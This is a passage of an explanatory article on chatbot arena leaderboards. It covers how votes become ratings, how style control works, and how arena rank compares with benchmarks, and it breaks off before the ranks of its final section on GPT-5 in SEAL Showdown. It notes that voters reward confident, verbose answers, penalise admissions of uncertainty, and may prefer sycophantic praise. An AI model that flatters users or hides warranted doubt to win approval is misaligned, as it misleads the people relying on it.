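# Are Chat Models Optimised for Arena Votes Better Assistants? Arena Rank Compared with Expert Judgement, Task Benchmarks, Retention and Safety

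## What is an arena ranking, and what is an arena-optimised model?

A chat model is a large language model trained to answer people in conversation, like those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Such models are hard to compare because much of what people ask them has no single right answer. One way to compare them is an arena, a public website where visitors put their own question to two anonymous models and vote for the answer they prefer. The site turns the votes into a ranking. The best-known arena opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena and has been called Arena since January 2026. Leading developers widely cite its ranking, and some train or select models partly to do well on it. Whether this gives users a better assistant depends on what the votes measure and how the developer won them.

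### One battle

A visitor types a prompt. Arena draws two models, sends the prompt to both and shows the answers side by side as "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation with both models or vote at once, using one of four buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad. Arena shows the models' names only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes count towards the ranking only if cast while the names were hidden. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the project's main technical paper, reports that the project also filters out conversations containing the name of a model or its maker, because the models are then no longer anonymous.

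The Arena team asked for comparisons rather than marks out of ten because it saw no way to make so many strangers mark to the same standard. That now looks like a good decision, because voters became harder to satisfy but kept preferring the same model. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.26 million Arena votes, cast from May 2023 to August 2024, on pairs of fixed model versions. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, on a mean of 17.1%. Yet in 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed flat. The drawback of comparisons is that a model can rank high even if nobody found its answers good enough.

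Votes also come quickly. In the data that Chiang and colleagues describe, conversations averaged 1.3 turns, so most votes followed a single exchange. The person who asks the question also judges the answers, so someone who asks Arena a medical question because she doesn't know the answer must then decide which of two answers is better.

### From votes to ratings

Arena converts votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons. Each model gets one number for its strength, ξ, and the chance that A beats B depends only on the difference between the two numbers:

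P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(ξB − ξA))

Arena's software finds the set of model strengths that makes the recorded votes most probable. A win over a strong opponent counts for more than a win over a weak one, and two models that were never paired can still be compared through shared opponents. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a critical audit of the site, explains that a simple average of win rates would have neither property.

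The published ratings look like chess ratings because Arena multiplies the coefficients by 400 and adds 1000, a step it describes as purely cosmetic. With strengths expressed in base 10 rather than base e, the formula becomes the Elo formula from chess:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((RB − RA) / 400))

A lead of 400 points therefore means odds of ten to one. For a lead of 50 points, 10^(−50/400) is about 0.75, and 1/1.75 is about 0.57, so the leader should win about 57% of decisive votes. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena: New models & Elo system update* (2023) listed two versions of GPT-4 at 1201 and 1152. With that gap, the lower-rated version should still win about 43% of decisive votes between the two.

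(Strictly, 57% is a share of points, because LMSYS counted a tie as half a win and half a loss. If 30 votes in a hundred were ties, the leader would collect 15 points from those and need 42 of the other 70 votes, or 60%.)

LMSYS originally used the chess federations' updating rule, which gives recent games more weight. It switched to Bradley-Terry in December 2023, reasoning that most models, unlike chess players, stay the same, so the order of the votes should not matter. Arena rank, a model's place in the list, depends on the ratings and their margins of error. Under Chiang and colleagues' method, a model's rank is one plus the number of models whose whole confidence interval lies above its own, so several models can share first place.

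Singh and colleagues list three assumptions the method depends on: that the votes are a fair sample of each model's performance, that preferences are transitive (if A beats B and B beats C, then A would beat C), and that chains of shared opponents connect all the models. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) objects that rankings of this kind average over all voters as though they wanted the same thing.

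### Who runs Arena

LMSYS, a research collective that began at the University of California, Berkeley, opened Chatbot Arena in late April 2023. Its launch post, *Chatbot Arena* (2023), ranked nine models on 4,700 votes, and LMSYS's own model, Vicuna, came first. By January 2024 the site had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users. It moved to its own web address in September 2024 (LMSYS, *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena*, 2024) and became a company in April 2025. The Next Web (2026) names the founders as Anastasios Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang, both postdoctoral researchers at Berkeley, and Ion Stoica, a professor there.

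In May 2025, PYMNTS's *Chatbot Arena Raises $100 Million for Platform That Compares AI Models* relayed a $600 million valuation of the company from unnamed sources. That September, the company began selling evaluations to businesses and AI laboratories. In January 2026 it announced a further $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion, and named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the laboratories that use its evaluations to improve their models (LMArena, 2026). By mid-2026 Arena claimed annualised revenue of $100 million, over 10 million monthly users and more than 82 million votes. Its latest round, by October 2026, raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation*, which relays TechCrunch.

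Arena therefore gets part of its revenue from companies whose models it ranks. This is not evidence that anyone adjusts the ranking for a customer, and Arena publishes its ranking code and some of its data. But laboratories now pay for detailed information about what Arena's voters like, and they presumably intend to use it.

### How developers train a chat model, and where votes enter

Chat models are trained in stages. In pre-training, a neural network learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text. The resulting model can continue almost any document but does not reliably answer questions. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer teaches it to do so by training it to imitate good answers to example prompts. After that, the developer mostly trains the model by scoring its own answers rather than giving it examples to imitate.

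The scores can come from people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a second network, the reward model, to predict their choices. The usual formula is Bradley-Terry again, with answers in place of models. If r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, then

P(people prefer y1 to y2) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(x, y2) − r(x, y1)))

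Reinforcement learning then adjusts the chat model so that its answers earn a higher r, usually with a penalty for differing too much from the starting model. Direct preference optimisation trains the chat model without a separate reward model, raising the probability of the preferred answer in each pair relative to the rejected one, with the starting model as the baseline. For mathematics and programming, developers can also base the reward on an automatic check, such as whether the code passes its tests, rather than on preferences.

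Developers can use material from Arena at any stage after pre-training. They can pair visitors' prompts with a strong model's answers for supervised fine-tuning. Pairs of answers with a vote are preference data, which can be used to train a reward model or for direct preference optimisation. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users inside a product can also serve as preference data, but they need some processing first because each rates one answer instead of comparing two. A developer with several finished candidates can also use the arena score to decide which to release. Under the rules of April 2026 in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a provider that tests an unreleased model receives conversation data from the test to help improve the model.

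### Three ways to optimise for an arena

An arena-optimised model is one that its developer trained on arena-like data, picked from several variants by arena score, or styled to win arena votes. A developer may well use all three methods at once, but they work differently.

Training on arena-like data tunes a model to the requests that Arena's visitors make and the answers they favour. This is not inherently wrong, since the visitors are real people and some of their requests are hard. How much the gain carries over to a developer's other users depends on how closely those users resemble Arena's visitors and how well the voters judged.

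A provider can pick its best-scoring variant without training on votes. Arena's rules let it test several unreleased variants under code names and see the results privately, with at least 1,000 votes for each variant unless the provider withdraws it. LMArena's *The first Chatbot Arena Leaderboard (May 2023)* (2025) counted more than 300 such pre-release evaluations by April 2025. Singh and colleagues point out that the highest of several measured ratings has probably benefited from luck, because each is the true rating plus some sampling error. If ten variants are equally good and each rating has a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating will be about 15 points too high on average. Arena marks a score as preliminary until enough fresh votes arrive after the public release, and those votes should remove the effect of luck. They won't remove a real preference among voters for the chosen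 variant, which may or may not reflect quality.

Styling means changing the length, layout or tone of answers while leaving their substance largely unchanged. A developer can do this in training or through the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the conversation), which Arena lets the provider choose. Arena can adjust its ratings for length and formatting ("style control"), but only for the features it measures. The best-known Arena entry of this general kind is a version of Meta's Llama 4 from spring 2025, which Arena described at the time as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025).

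### Correlation across models, and the effect of optimising one

People who argue about arenas tend to confuse two questions. The first is whether models with a high Arena rank also tend to do well by other measures. The second is whether pushing a particular model up the ranking makes that model better. The first is a question of correlation, and a table with two columns of scores for many models can answer it. The second is about the effect of optimisation and is harder to answer, because it requires comparing the same model before and after optimisation, or variants that differ only in how hard the developer optimised for votes.

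The usual reason for expecting different answers is Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart held that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it for control. Singh and colleagues also cite the more popular wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

A toy calculation with invented numbers illustrates the mechanism. Suppose a model's arena rating is the sum of its quality, meaning whatever makes its answers useful, and its appeal, meaning whatever else wins votes. Models on the market differ enormously in size, age and training budget, so suppose quality has a standard deviation of 100 points across them, while appeal varies independently with a standard deviation of 30. The correlation between rating and quality is then about 0.96, so anyone choosing between existing models could rely on the ranking.

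Now suppose a developer has ten variants of one nearly finished model and picks the one with the highest rating. The variants share almost everything that determines quality, so assume that quality varies among them by only 5 points and appeal by 20. Ignoring sampling error, the expected gain in rating is about 32 points, of which about 2 are quality. If the more appealing variants tend to be worse, for instance because voters like a confident tone and the confident variants leave out warranted doubts, the gain in quality can be zero or negative. The correlation of 0.96 across the market would not reveal this. It could stay that high even if every developer selected variants this way. For example, adding 50 points of appeal to every model would change neither their order nor their quality.

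This does not prove that optimising for votes is harmful. Goodhart's law describes a common pattern, but it does not apply when the easiest way to win more votes is to give more correct answers. That may have been the case in 2023, when weak models made obvious mistakes. The disagreement is therefore about an empirical question, which is what wins a model more votes once it is already good.

### What else "better" could mean

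Testing whether votes track quality requires measures of quality other than votes. Each of these measures is based on a different definition of a good assistant.

| Measure | What evaluators record | The better assistant is the one that |
|---|---|---|
| Task benchmark | Results on a fixed set of problems, checked against known answers or automatic tests | solves more of the problems |
| Expert judgement | Ratings by people qualified in the subject | gives answers that satisfy someone able to spot the errors |
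| Measured results | What happened when people used the answers | leaves people doing better at the task |
| Retention | The share of users who come back after a set time | people keep choosing to use |
| Sycophancy | How often the model gives way to or flatters the user when it shouldn't | corrects people when they need it |
| Safety | Harmful help, dangerous advice, unauthorised actions | does less damage, including to people outside the conversation |

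Sycophancy means agreeing with, flattering or validating users when the case calls for correction, qualification or resistance. Praising a business plan is sycophantic if the plan's costs exceed its revenue, for example, but not if the plan is sound. The person with the flawed plan may well prefer praise to an accurate answer.

Some of these measures are more independent of the votes than others. Retention also depends on what users like, so a model that people enjoy using could do well on both without helping them. Agreement between votes and measured results would be stronger evidence that a model helps, because whether a program runs doesn't depend on how much the user liked the explanation.

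## What do arena voters reward?

An arena vote records a choice but not the reason for it, so researchers infer what voters reward by looking for properties that are more common in winning answers than in losing ones. They have found that voters like long, well-organised and confident answers. Voters also like correct answers, although it is harder to say how much.

### Traits of winning answers

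In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to label 10,000 English-language conversations that Arena collected between June and August 2024. For each of 40 traits, such as confidence, the model picked the answer in each pair that showed more of the trait, or chose both or neither. The researchers then compared these labels with the votes.

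Their measure of the match, which they call strength, multiplies two numbers. Relevance is the share of pairs in which the labelling model picked one answer over the other. Cohen's kappa is a standard measure of agreement between two judges, corrected for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

strength = κ × relevance

Here p_o is the share of pairs on which the labels and the votes agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Findeis and colleagues set p_e to one half, so κ is 2p_o − 1. This gives strength a simple meaning. Leaving tied votes aside, it is the share of pairs in which the winner showed more of the trait, minus the share in which the loser did. These were the five highest and five lowest results:

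| Trait | Strength |
|---|---|
| More structured formatting | 0.17 |
| More verbose | 0.16 |
| More factually correct | 0.11 |
| More examples | 0.10 |
| More confident statements | 0.10 |
| Ends with a follow-up question | −0.03 |
| Refuses to answer | −0.05 |
| Admits limits or uncertainty more | −0.05 |
| More avoidant tone | −0.07 |
| More concise | −0.09 |

Correctness ranks third of the 40 traits. Strength is low for any trait that rarely separates two answers, and two good models will often both get the facts right, so the table doesn't show that voters care more about formatting than about truth. Suppose, with invented numbers, that answers differ in correctness in 20% of pairs and in verbosity in 80%. A strength of 0.11 for correctness would then mean that the more correct answer won about 78% of the votes where the answers differed in correctness, while a strength of 0.16 for verbosity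 would mean that the wordier answer won only 60% of the votes where they differed in verbosity.

The correctness figure is also less reliable than the ones for style. Two of the researchers labelled 101 pairs by hand to check the labelling model. Where both they and the model labelled a trait as applicable, they agreed on which answer was wordier 95% of the time, but on which was more correct only 64% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. If the model's errors were random, they would have shrunk the measured strength to less than a third of its true size. But the errors may not be random. The labels for correctness tended to coincide with those for structure, verbosity and confidence, and Findeis and colleagues warn that the labelling model's biases may exaggerate the overlap. If the model labelled tidy answers as correct, voters would seem more interested in correctness than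 they are. The result is therefore decent evidence that correctness wins votes, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate of how many.

It is more worrying that voters reward confidence and penalise admissions of uncertainty. When a question has no known answer, an assistant that says so is better than one that doesn't. However, the strengths of these effects are averages over all kinds of prompt, and hedging on an easy question is just a nuisance.

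### Style control

A list of traits doesn't separate a model's style from its strength. If the best models write long answers, long answers will win often even if no voter cares about length. Researchers therefore include style as a variable in the Bradley-Terry model.

Arena's team first did so in 2024, after GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, had placed near the top of the ranking. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena*, a commentary from the time, went through its battles against Claude 3.5 Sonnet and noted the small model's distinctive use of lists and line breaks, as well as Claude's readiness to refuse. That August, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced style control. In the notation used earlier for model strengths, the formula becomes

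P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ξA − ξB + γ1·d1 + γ2·d2 + …))

Each d is the difference between the two answers in one feature, such as length or the number of headers, scaled to a standard deviation of 1. Each γ is a coefficient that the software estimates from the votes together with the model strengths. If the two answers have the same style, every d is zero and the formula reduces to the ordinary one. The resulting ratings therefore estimate how models would fare if their answers did not differ in the measured features.

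LMSYS found that a length advantage of one standard deviation multiplied a response's odds of winning by e^0.249, an increase of 28%. The same advantage in lists, headers or bold text increased the odds by 2% or 3%. When LMSYS controlled for all four features, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th place to 11th and xAI's Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) extended the method to emoji and tone. A language model sorted answers into five classes by tone. Very positive answers beat neutral ones in 64% of votes and negative ones in 78%. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, in 54% of votes, perhaps because some visitors ask for insults and enjoy them. But the coefficients for tone were small, at 0.029 for very positive and −0.026 for neutral, compared with 0.238 for length. Much of the 64%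 win rate for very positive answers is therefore probably due to other factors, such as their length or the strength of the models that wrote them. The coefficient for emoji was practically zero. The combined adjustment for style and tone still lowered the rank of Grok-3 and the experimental Llama 4 entry, both known for their expressive style, and raised that of the drier Claude 3.7.

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, which describes a rival arena, also found strong preferences for length and formatting. These preferences don't seem to be fading. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which covers votes from April to July 2025, reports fairly stable style coefficients over time. The preferences do vary with the task. In August 2025 Arena set its ranking of search-assisted models to the plain formula because style had different effects there, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*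 (2026).

### The French arena

*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) is a more detailed study of style, based on votes from Compar:IA, an arena that the French government opened to the public in October 2024. It started from 137,293 French-language votes that picked a winner, and analysed 116 models. It measured only the text on the voter's screen at the time of the vote. Zilinskas is affiliated with Compar:IA.

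They fitted two main versions of the style-controlled formula. One had five formatting features, and the full version added length, readability, sentence structure and vocabulary variety. They measured variety by sliding a 50-word window along the answer and averaging the share of distinct words inside it, which hardly depends on total length. The table gives the change in the odds of winning for a one-standard-deviation difference in each feature.

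| Feature | Formatting alone | Full model |
|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +0.8% | +2.4% |
| Length | not included | +8.3% |
| Vocabulary variety | not included | +16.8% |

(The +0.8% for code blocks and the +1.7% for lists are small enough to be chance.)

These effects are modest on any one vote. Between two otherwise equal models, 19% better odds raise the chance of winning from 50% to about 54%, and 11% better odds raise it to just under 53%. On Arena's rating scale, those gains would be about 30 and 18 points.

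The figures for individual features need some care, because long answers also tend to contain more bold text and lists. When features rise and fall together, the regression's estimate for each one depends on which others are included. This helps explain an apparent conflict with Arena's results, where length mattered far more than anything else. Length had the largest coefficient in the French data too, until Zilinskas and colleagues added the language measures, some of which overlap with it. The two teams also scaled their features differently, so the sizes of their coefficients aren't comparable.

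The associations for bold text and vocabulary variety were the most consistent across versions. Voters may like variety because they dislike repetition, or because varied answers contain more specific terms. Leaving out capitalised words, as a rough way to exclude names, only reduced the association for variety to +13.3%.

Bold text also mattered much less in longer conversations. In a formatting-only model that allowed for this difference, one standard deviation more bold text was associated with 30.1% higher odds of winning when the vote followed a single question and 7.4% higher odds when it followed several. In the full model, the figures were 15.8% and 3.1%. The association with vocabulary variety barely changed. Zilinskas and colleagues suggest that bold text helps voters find an answer's main points, and that it matters less once they have seen how each model handles follow-up questions.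 But users choose whether to continue, so longer conversations may involve different people and tasks. 89% of the French votes and most Arena votes came after one question.

Modest effects on single votes can add up to large changes in rank. Many models have similar ratings, so a model that uses a lot of bold in almost every battle gets a small but constant advantage that can lift it above many of them. The full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by ten ranks or more. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which formats heavily, fell 48 places, and the more concise GPT-5.3 rose 43. Compar:IA's own site controls for length and formatting by default. On 27 July 2026, turning that control off moved GPT-5.3 from 1st to 47th and Mistral Medium from 28th to 2nd.

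The raw ratings and the fully adjusted ones still correlate at 0.931, so style does not explain the whole ranking. Both lists will usually rank a very strong model above a very weak one. The choice of list matters more for models of similar strength, which are the ones developers compete over.

### Is good formatting a bias or a part of quality?

Whether style control makes arena ratings more accurate depends on why voters prefer certain styles. Voters may choose an answer with more bold text because it looks more professional, without having read it closely. In that case, removing the effect of style brings the ratings nearer to the models' real usefulness. Alternatively, stronger models may organise their answers better, in ways that help readers, in which case style control penalises them for being more useful. Zilinskas and colleagues describe both explanations and conclude that their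 data can't show how much each contributes.

Some of their findings suggest that appearance sways voters. Bold text was less strongly associated with winning in longer conversations, as one would expect if it worked mainly on first impressions. The association was also stronger among the lowest-rated models (+20.3%) than among the highest (+13.5%), which might mean that formatting helps to disguise weak content. Other findings suggest that voters reward what is useful. Extra length was associated with much better odds of winning in battles between shorter answers (+44.6% per standard deviation) but only slightly better odds between longer ones (+6.3%). This pattern fits voters who want complete answers better than voters who are simply impressed by length. Code blocks were associated with winning when the prompt asked for code (+13.1%) and with losing when it asked for a piece of writing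 (−6.1%). That looks like people rewarding formatting where it is useful, although the researchers sorted prompts into tasks with keyword rules that nobody has validated.

None of this is strong evidence, because both explanations can fit the same votes. In one hypothetical arena, voters like bold text for its own sake, and models use it more or less at random. In another, voters care only about whether an answer is well organised, and models use bold mainly in well-organised answers. Bold answers win more often in both arenas, and a regression on the votes could give bold the same coefficient. Adjusting for bold would improve the ranking in the first arena but make it worse in the second.

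More control variables would help only if one of them measured each answer's quality separately from its style, and researchers have no such measurement for ordinary arena prompts. LMSYS acknowledged this problem in 2024, giving the example of a reasoning problem, where working through the steps makes an answer both longer and better. Task benchmarks haven't settled the matter either, because the adjusted French ranking does not clearly agree with them better than the raw ranking does.

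The correction for position is easier to defend. In 2026 Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had converted into battles partway through, and found that these voters favoured the model on the left. Position has nothing to do with quality, so Arena added a term for it to the formula. It also added a term for models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier answers, because they had an advantage too. LMArena had already noticed in 2025 that Gemini models did better when the earlier answers came from other Gemini models. As with style, it is unclear whether this advantage reflects quality. Voters may just like consistency, or a model may be better at continuing a conversation that resembles its own work.

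An arena could test whether formatting itself wins votes by removing the bold and header formatting from an answer, keeping the words the same, and randomly choosing which version each voter sees against the same opponent. Any difference in win rate would then be due to the markup. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend this experiment and predict that, if their explanation is right, the markup will change more votes after one question than after several. LMSYS announced in 2024 that it wanted to run randomised trials of length and markdown, but two years later Zilinskas and colleagues still list such an experiment as the missing step.

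The experiment would not fully settle the dispute, because if the formatted version won more often, readers might have been swayed by its appearance or might have understood it better. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that makes the second explanation plausible. Across 103 studies, headings, emphasis and similar cues helped people, on average, to remember and apply what they were learning. An arena would therefore also need to test whether voters understood the formatted version better, for instance by asking them a question about its content. Length is harder to test, because it is difficult to make an answer much longer without changing what it says.

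Even if style control removes real quality from today's ratings, formatting could still be a bad thing for developers to optimise. Bold text may now mostly mark well-organised answers, but a developer can easily train a model to use more of it without organising its answers any better. If voters rely on bold text as a sign of quality, the model will gain votes anyway.

### Who votes

The voters in these studies chose to visit an arena, and researchers know little about who they are. The main fields of LMArena's published data describe the conversation and the vote, but not the voter's age, education or occupation. In mid-2025, voters wrote prompts in more than 100 languages, with slightly over half in English. About 26% of prompts involved coding, 12% creative writing and 7% mathematics. When LMArena introduced an expert-level category in November 2025, it placed only 5.5% of prompts there.

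The French data do not show which votes came from the same person, so a few enthusiasts could have cast many of them. Since September 2025, Arena has removed votes from users whose voting patterns look arbitrary. The converted chats bring in people who came to talk to one model rather than to compare two, and their prompts tend to be longer and harder. None of this makes the voters representative of the public or of any company's customers.

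One alternative is to recruit the voters. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, did this for HUMAINE, a ranking run by their employer, Prolific, which supplies research participants. They recruited 23,404 people from 22 demographic groups in the United States and Britain, who held multi-turn conversations and compared 28 models on five dimensions. The researchers then weighted the results to match census data. If people under 30 made up 40% of the panel but 20% of the population, for example, weighting would halve their influence on the overall ranking.

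Petrova and colleagues report that age divided participants more than any other demographic characteristic, and that a model's rank can shift substantially from one age group to another. An arena whose visitors are mostly young or mostly old could therefore produce a ranking that is wrong for everyone else, and more votes from the same sort of visitor would not correct it. Petrova and colleagues still put the probability that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best of the 28 models overall at 95.6%.

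HUMAINE shows that it matters who votes, but it doesn't show how much a balanced panel would reorder Arena's own list. Its participants also had longer conversations and answered more specific questions than Arena's visitors do, so a difference between the two rankings need not come from demographics. Findeis and colleagues made a small comparison of voters' tastes by applying their trait labels to PRISM, a collection of about 8,000 conversations on controversial subjects with a demographically diverse set of participants. PRISM's participants also rewarded verbosity, confidence and correctness, but they wanted politer and less casual language than Arena's voters did. The difference could come from the people or from the subjects they discussed.

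The HUMAINE panel also suggests that a single overall vote leaves out judgements about trust, ethics and safety. Only 10% of comparisons ended in a tie when participants had to name an overall winner, but 65% did when they had to say which model did better on trust, ethics and safety. Most people could say which assistant they preferred after an ordinary conversation, but the conversation had given them little reason to think one was more trustworthy than the other.

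## Do models that rank high in arenas also score high on task benchmarks?

Across a wide range of models, those that rank high in arenas mostly score high on task benchmarks too. A model near the top of an arena will probably beat one near the bottom on a test of science questions or mathematics. Among the leading models, arena and benchmark rankings agree much less and often have different models in first place.

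### Comparing two rankings

Arena ratings and benchmark scores have different scales, so researchers usually compare the order of the models instead. Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, starts from the difference d between a model's ranks in the two lists. If no models tie, the formula for n models is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Identical orders give 1, opposite orders give −1, and unrelated orders give about 0.

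Chen, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *LivingArena*, list Arena's ratings from 10 June 2026 and published scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Six recent models appear in both lists:

| Model | Arena rating | Rank | MMLU-Pro | Rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1498 | 1 | 92.4 | 3 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1492 | 2 | 93.8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1474 | 3 | 94.2 | 1 | 4 |
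| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1471 | 4 | 88.7 | 5 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1457 | 5 | 91.5 | 4 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1434 | 6 | 85.2 | 6 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 10, so ρ is 1 − 60/210, or 0.71. The top three models are in exactly opposite order on the two measures, even though this ρ suggests decent agreement overall. The gaps between them are small on both measures. By the rating formula, Claude Opus 4.6 should win about 53% of decisive votes against GPT-5.5, which scores 1.8 percentage points higher on MMLU-Pro.

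Some researchers instead use Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that the two lists put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Of the 15 pairs in the table, 11 agree and 4 don't, so τ is 0.47. For the same data, τ is usually closer to zero than ρ, so a τ of 0.5 in one study may reflect as much agreement as a ρ of 0.7 in another.

### The French arena and seven benchmarks

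Zilinskas and colleagues made a broader comparison, using the ranking from Compar:IA, the French government's arena. They took benchmark scores from an archive kept by the research institute Epoch AI, as of 27 July 2026. They paired a score with a rank only when both were for the same version of a model, and left out any benchmark with fewer than ten pairs. The last column shows how much ρ changed when they adjusted the ranking for formatting, with a 95% interval.

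| Benchmark | What it tests | Models | ρ, raw ranking | Change after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions that are hard to look up | 32 | 0.753 | −0.011 (−0.063 to +0.035) |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | A composite of many benchmarks | 38 | 0.717 | −0.014 (−0.079 to +0.054) |
| FrontierMath | Very difficult mathematics | 13 | 0.699 | −0.044 (−0.223 to 0.000) |
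| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles on coloured grids | 10 | 0.537 | −0.049 (−0.367 to +0.209) |
| LiveBench | Regularly renewed questions in several fields | 17 | 0.419 | −0.142 (−0.485 to +0.097) |
| SciCode | Programming problems from scientific research | 12 | 0.413 | −0.014 (−0.149 to +0.073) |
| Aider Polyglot | Coding exercises in several programming languages | 10 | 0.382 | −0.036 (−0.314 to +0.199) |

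The figure for the Epoch Capabilities Index is the most informative because it covers the most models and the widest range of tasks. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, a ρ of 0.717 means that two randomly chosen models appear in the same order in both rankings about 76% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The French ranking's correlation with LMArena's is only slightly higher, at 0.792 across 49 models. This comparison is rough because the sets of models differ, but it suggests that one arena's ranking predicts benchmark scores nearly as well as it predicts another arena's ranking.

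The lower rows are much less reliable. By a standard approximation, the true correlation with the Epoch index probably lies between 0.5 and 0.85, while the one with Aider Polyglot could be anywhere from about −0.35 to 0.8. These ranges assume that the models are independent, but many are variants of one another. Each of the four lowest correlations is compatible with no relationship. The table therefore doesn't show that votes correlate more strongly with science knowledge than with programming ability.

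### Adjusting for style did not improve the agreement

Adjusting the arena ranking for formatting lowered its estimated correlation with all seven benchmarks, although every interval includes zero. If voters' taste for formatting merely obscured differences in capability, the adjustment should have raised the correlations. The seven results are not independent, because the benchmarks share many of the same models and strong models do well on most of them.

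Zilinskas and colleagues' full adjustment, which also covers length and language, lowered six of the correlations. The correlation with the Epoch index fell to 0.635. Only the correlation with Aider Polyglot rose, from 0.382 to 0.539, and with ten models the rise could easily be chance.

The data therefore don't show that style control makes a ranking worse, but they make a large improvement unlikely on the two best-covered benchmarks. The upper ends of the intervals for formatting control are +0.054 for the Epoch index and +0.035 for GPQA Diamond. This weakens the case for treating a style-controlled ranking as a ranking of capability with the bias removed.

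This doesn't show that heavy formatting makes answers more useful. If the most capable models happen to use more of it, adjusting for it would lower the correlation even if it did nothing for readers. The comparison with the Epoch index also omits some of the models whose positions depend most on style, including GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium, which changed places on Compar:IA's own site.

### Why the agreement weakens at the top

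The strength of a correlation depends on how much the models differ. The French comparison covers models ranging from small, cheap ones to expensive flagships. Almost any sensible measure will separate models that different, but telling the ten best apart is harder.

As in the earlier toy calculation, treat an arena rating as the sum of two independent parts, here one that rises with benchmark score and one that covers everything else voters respond to. If their standard deviations are s and e, the correlation between rating and benchmark score is

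r = s / √(s² + e²)

A correlation of 0.717 implies that e is about 0.97 times s, so the two parts matter almost equally. Now take a group of leading models whose benchmark scores vary only a third as much, while everything else varies as before. The correlation falls to 0.33 / √(0.33² + 0.97²), or about 0.32. The voters are no less discerning than before, but the models now differ less in what the benchmark measures. (This is the ordinary correlation between scores, but rank correlation behaves in much the same way.)

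Arena's text ranking agreed only moderately with the results of an automated tournament run by Chen and colleagues, though the sample was tiny. Ten recent models wrote questions for one another, and three other models checked the questions and graded the answers. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.41. GPT-5.5 won the tournament but ranked fifth of the ten on Arena, while Arena's leader, Claude Opus 4.6, came sixth in the tournament.

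The tournament also rewarded models for writing valid, difficult questions, which most Arena visitors don't need. Ranking the ten models only by the share of questions they answered correctly lowers the correlation with Arena to 0.16. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the second-best result, with 97.6% correct, but ranked ninth on Arena, while Claude Opus 4.7 answered 84.7% correctly and ranked second on Arena. Every question had one checkable answer, so the tournament left out much of what people use an assistant for, such as advice or help with a letter.

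Benchmarks also disagree with one another. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026), a study of multi-turn conversations in European languages, compared its own ranking of five models with several others. Kendall's τ was 0.60 with LMArena, 0.40 with GPQA Diamond, 0.20 with Humanity's Last Exam (a set of very hard academic questions) and 0.00 with BrowseComp (a test of finding obscure information online). Five models make only ten pairs, of which eight, seven, six and five respectively were in the same order, and a difference of one pair is weak evidence. *DR-Arena* (2026) reports that Arena's separate ranking of search-assisted models correlated positively with one research benchmark, on four systems, and at around −0.9 with another, on six.

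Part of the disagreement comes from error in the benchmarks. Epoch AI gives GLM-5.2 a score of 152.7 on its index, with an interval from 149.0 to 159.7. Other strong models score within that interval, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 154.9 in the July archive. On older tests such as MMLU-Pro, the leaders are close to the maximum score, which leaves little room to separate them. Low agreement at the top therefore does not prove that voters are choosing the wrong model.

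### GPT-5 on SEAL Showdown

Arena votes and benchmarks disagree about the versions of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, by more than measurement error can easily explain. GPT-5 Chat, a version for ChatGPT, answers without extended reasoning. The reasoning version works through a problem before it answers, and developers can set its effort to low, medium or high.

Scale AI entered these versions in SEAL Showdown, an arena it launched in September 2025. Scale is a data-labelling company, and Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025) describes its voters as unpaid contributors who get free access to leading models. They chat with a model of their choice in Scale's app, which occasionally shows them a second answer from another model and asks which they prefer. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown: Insights from GPT-5* (2025) reports these ranks:

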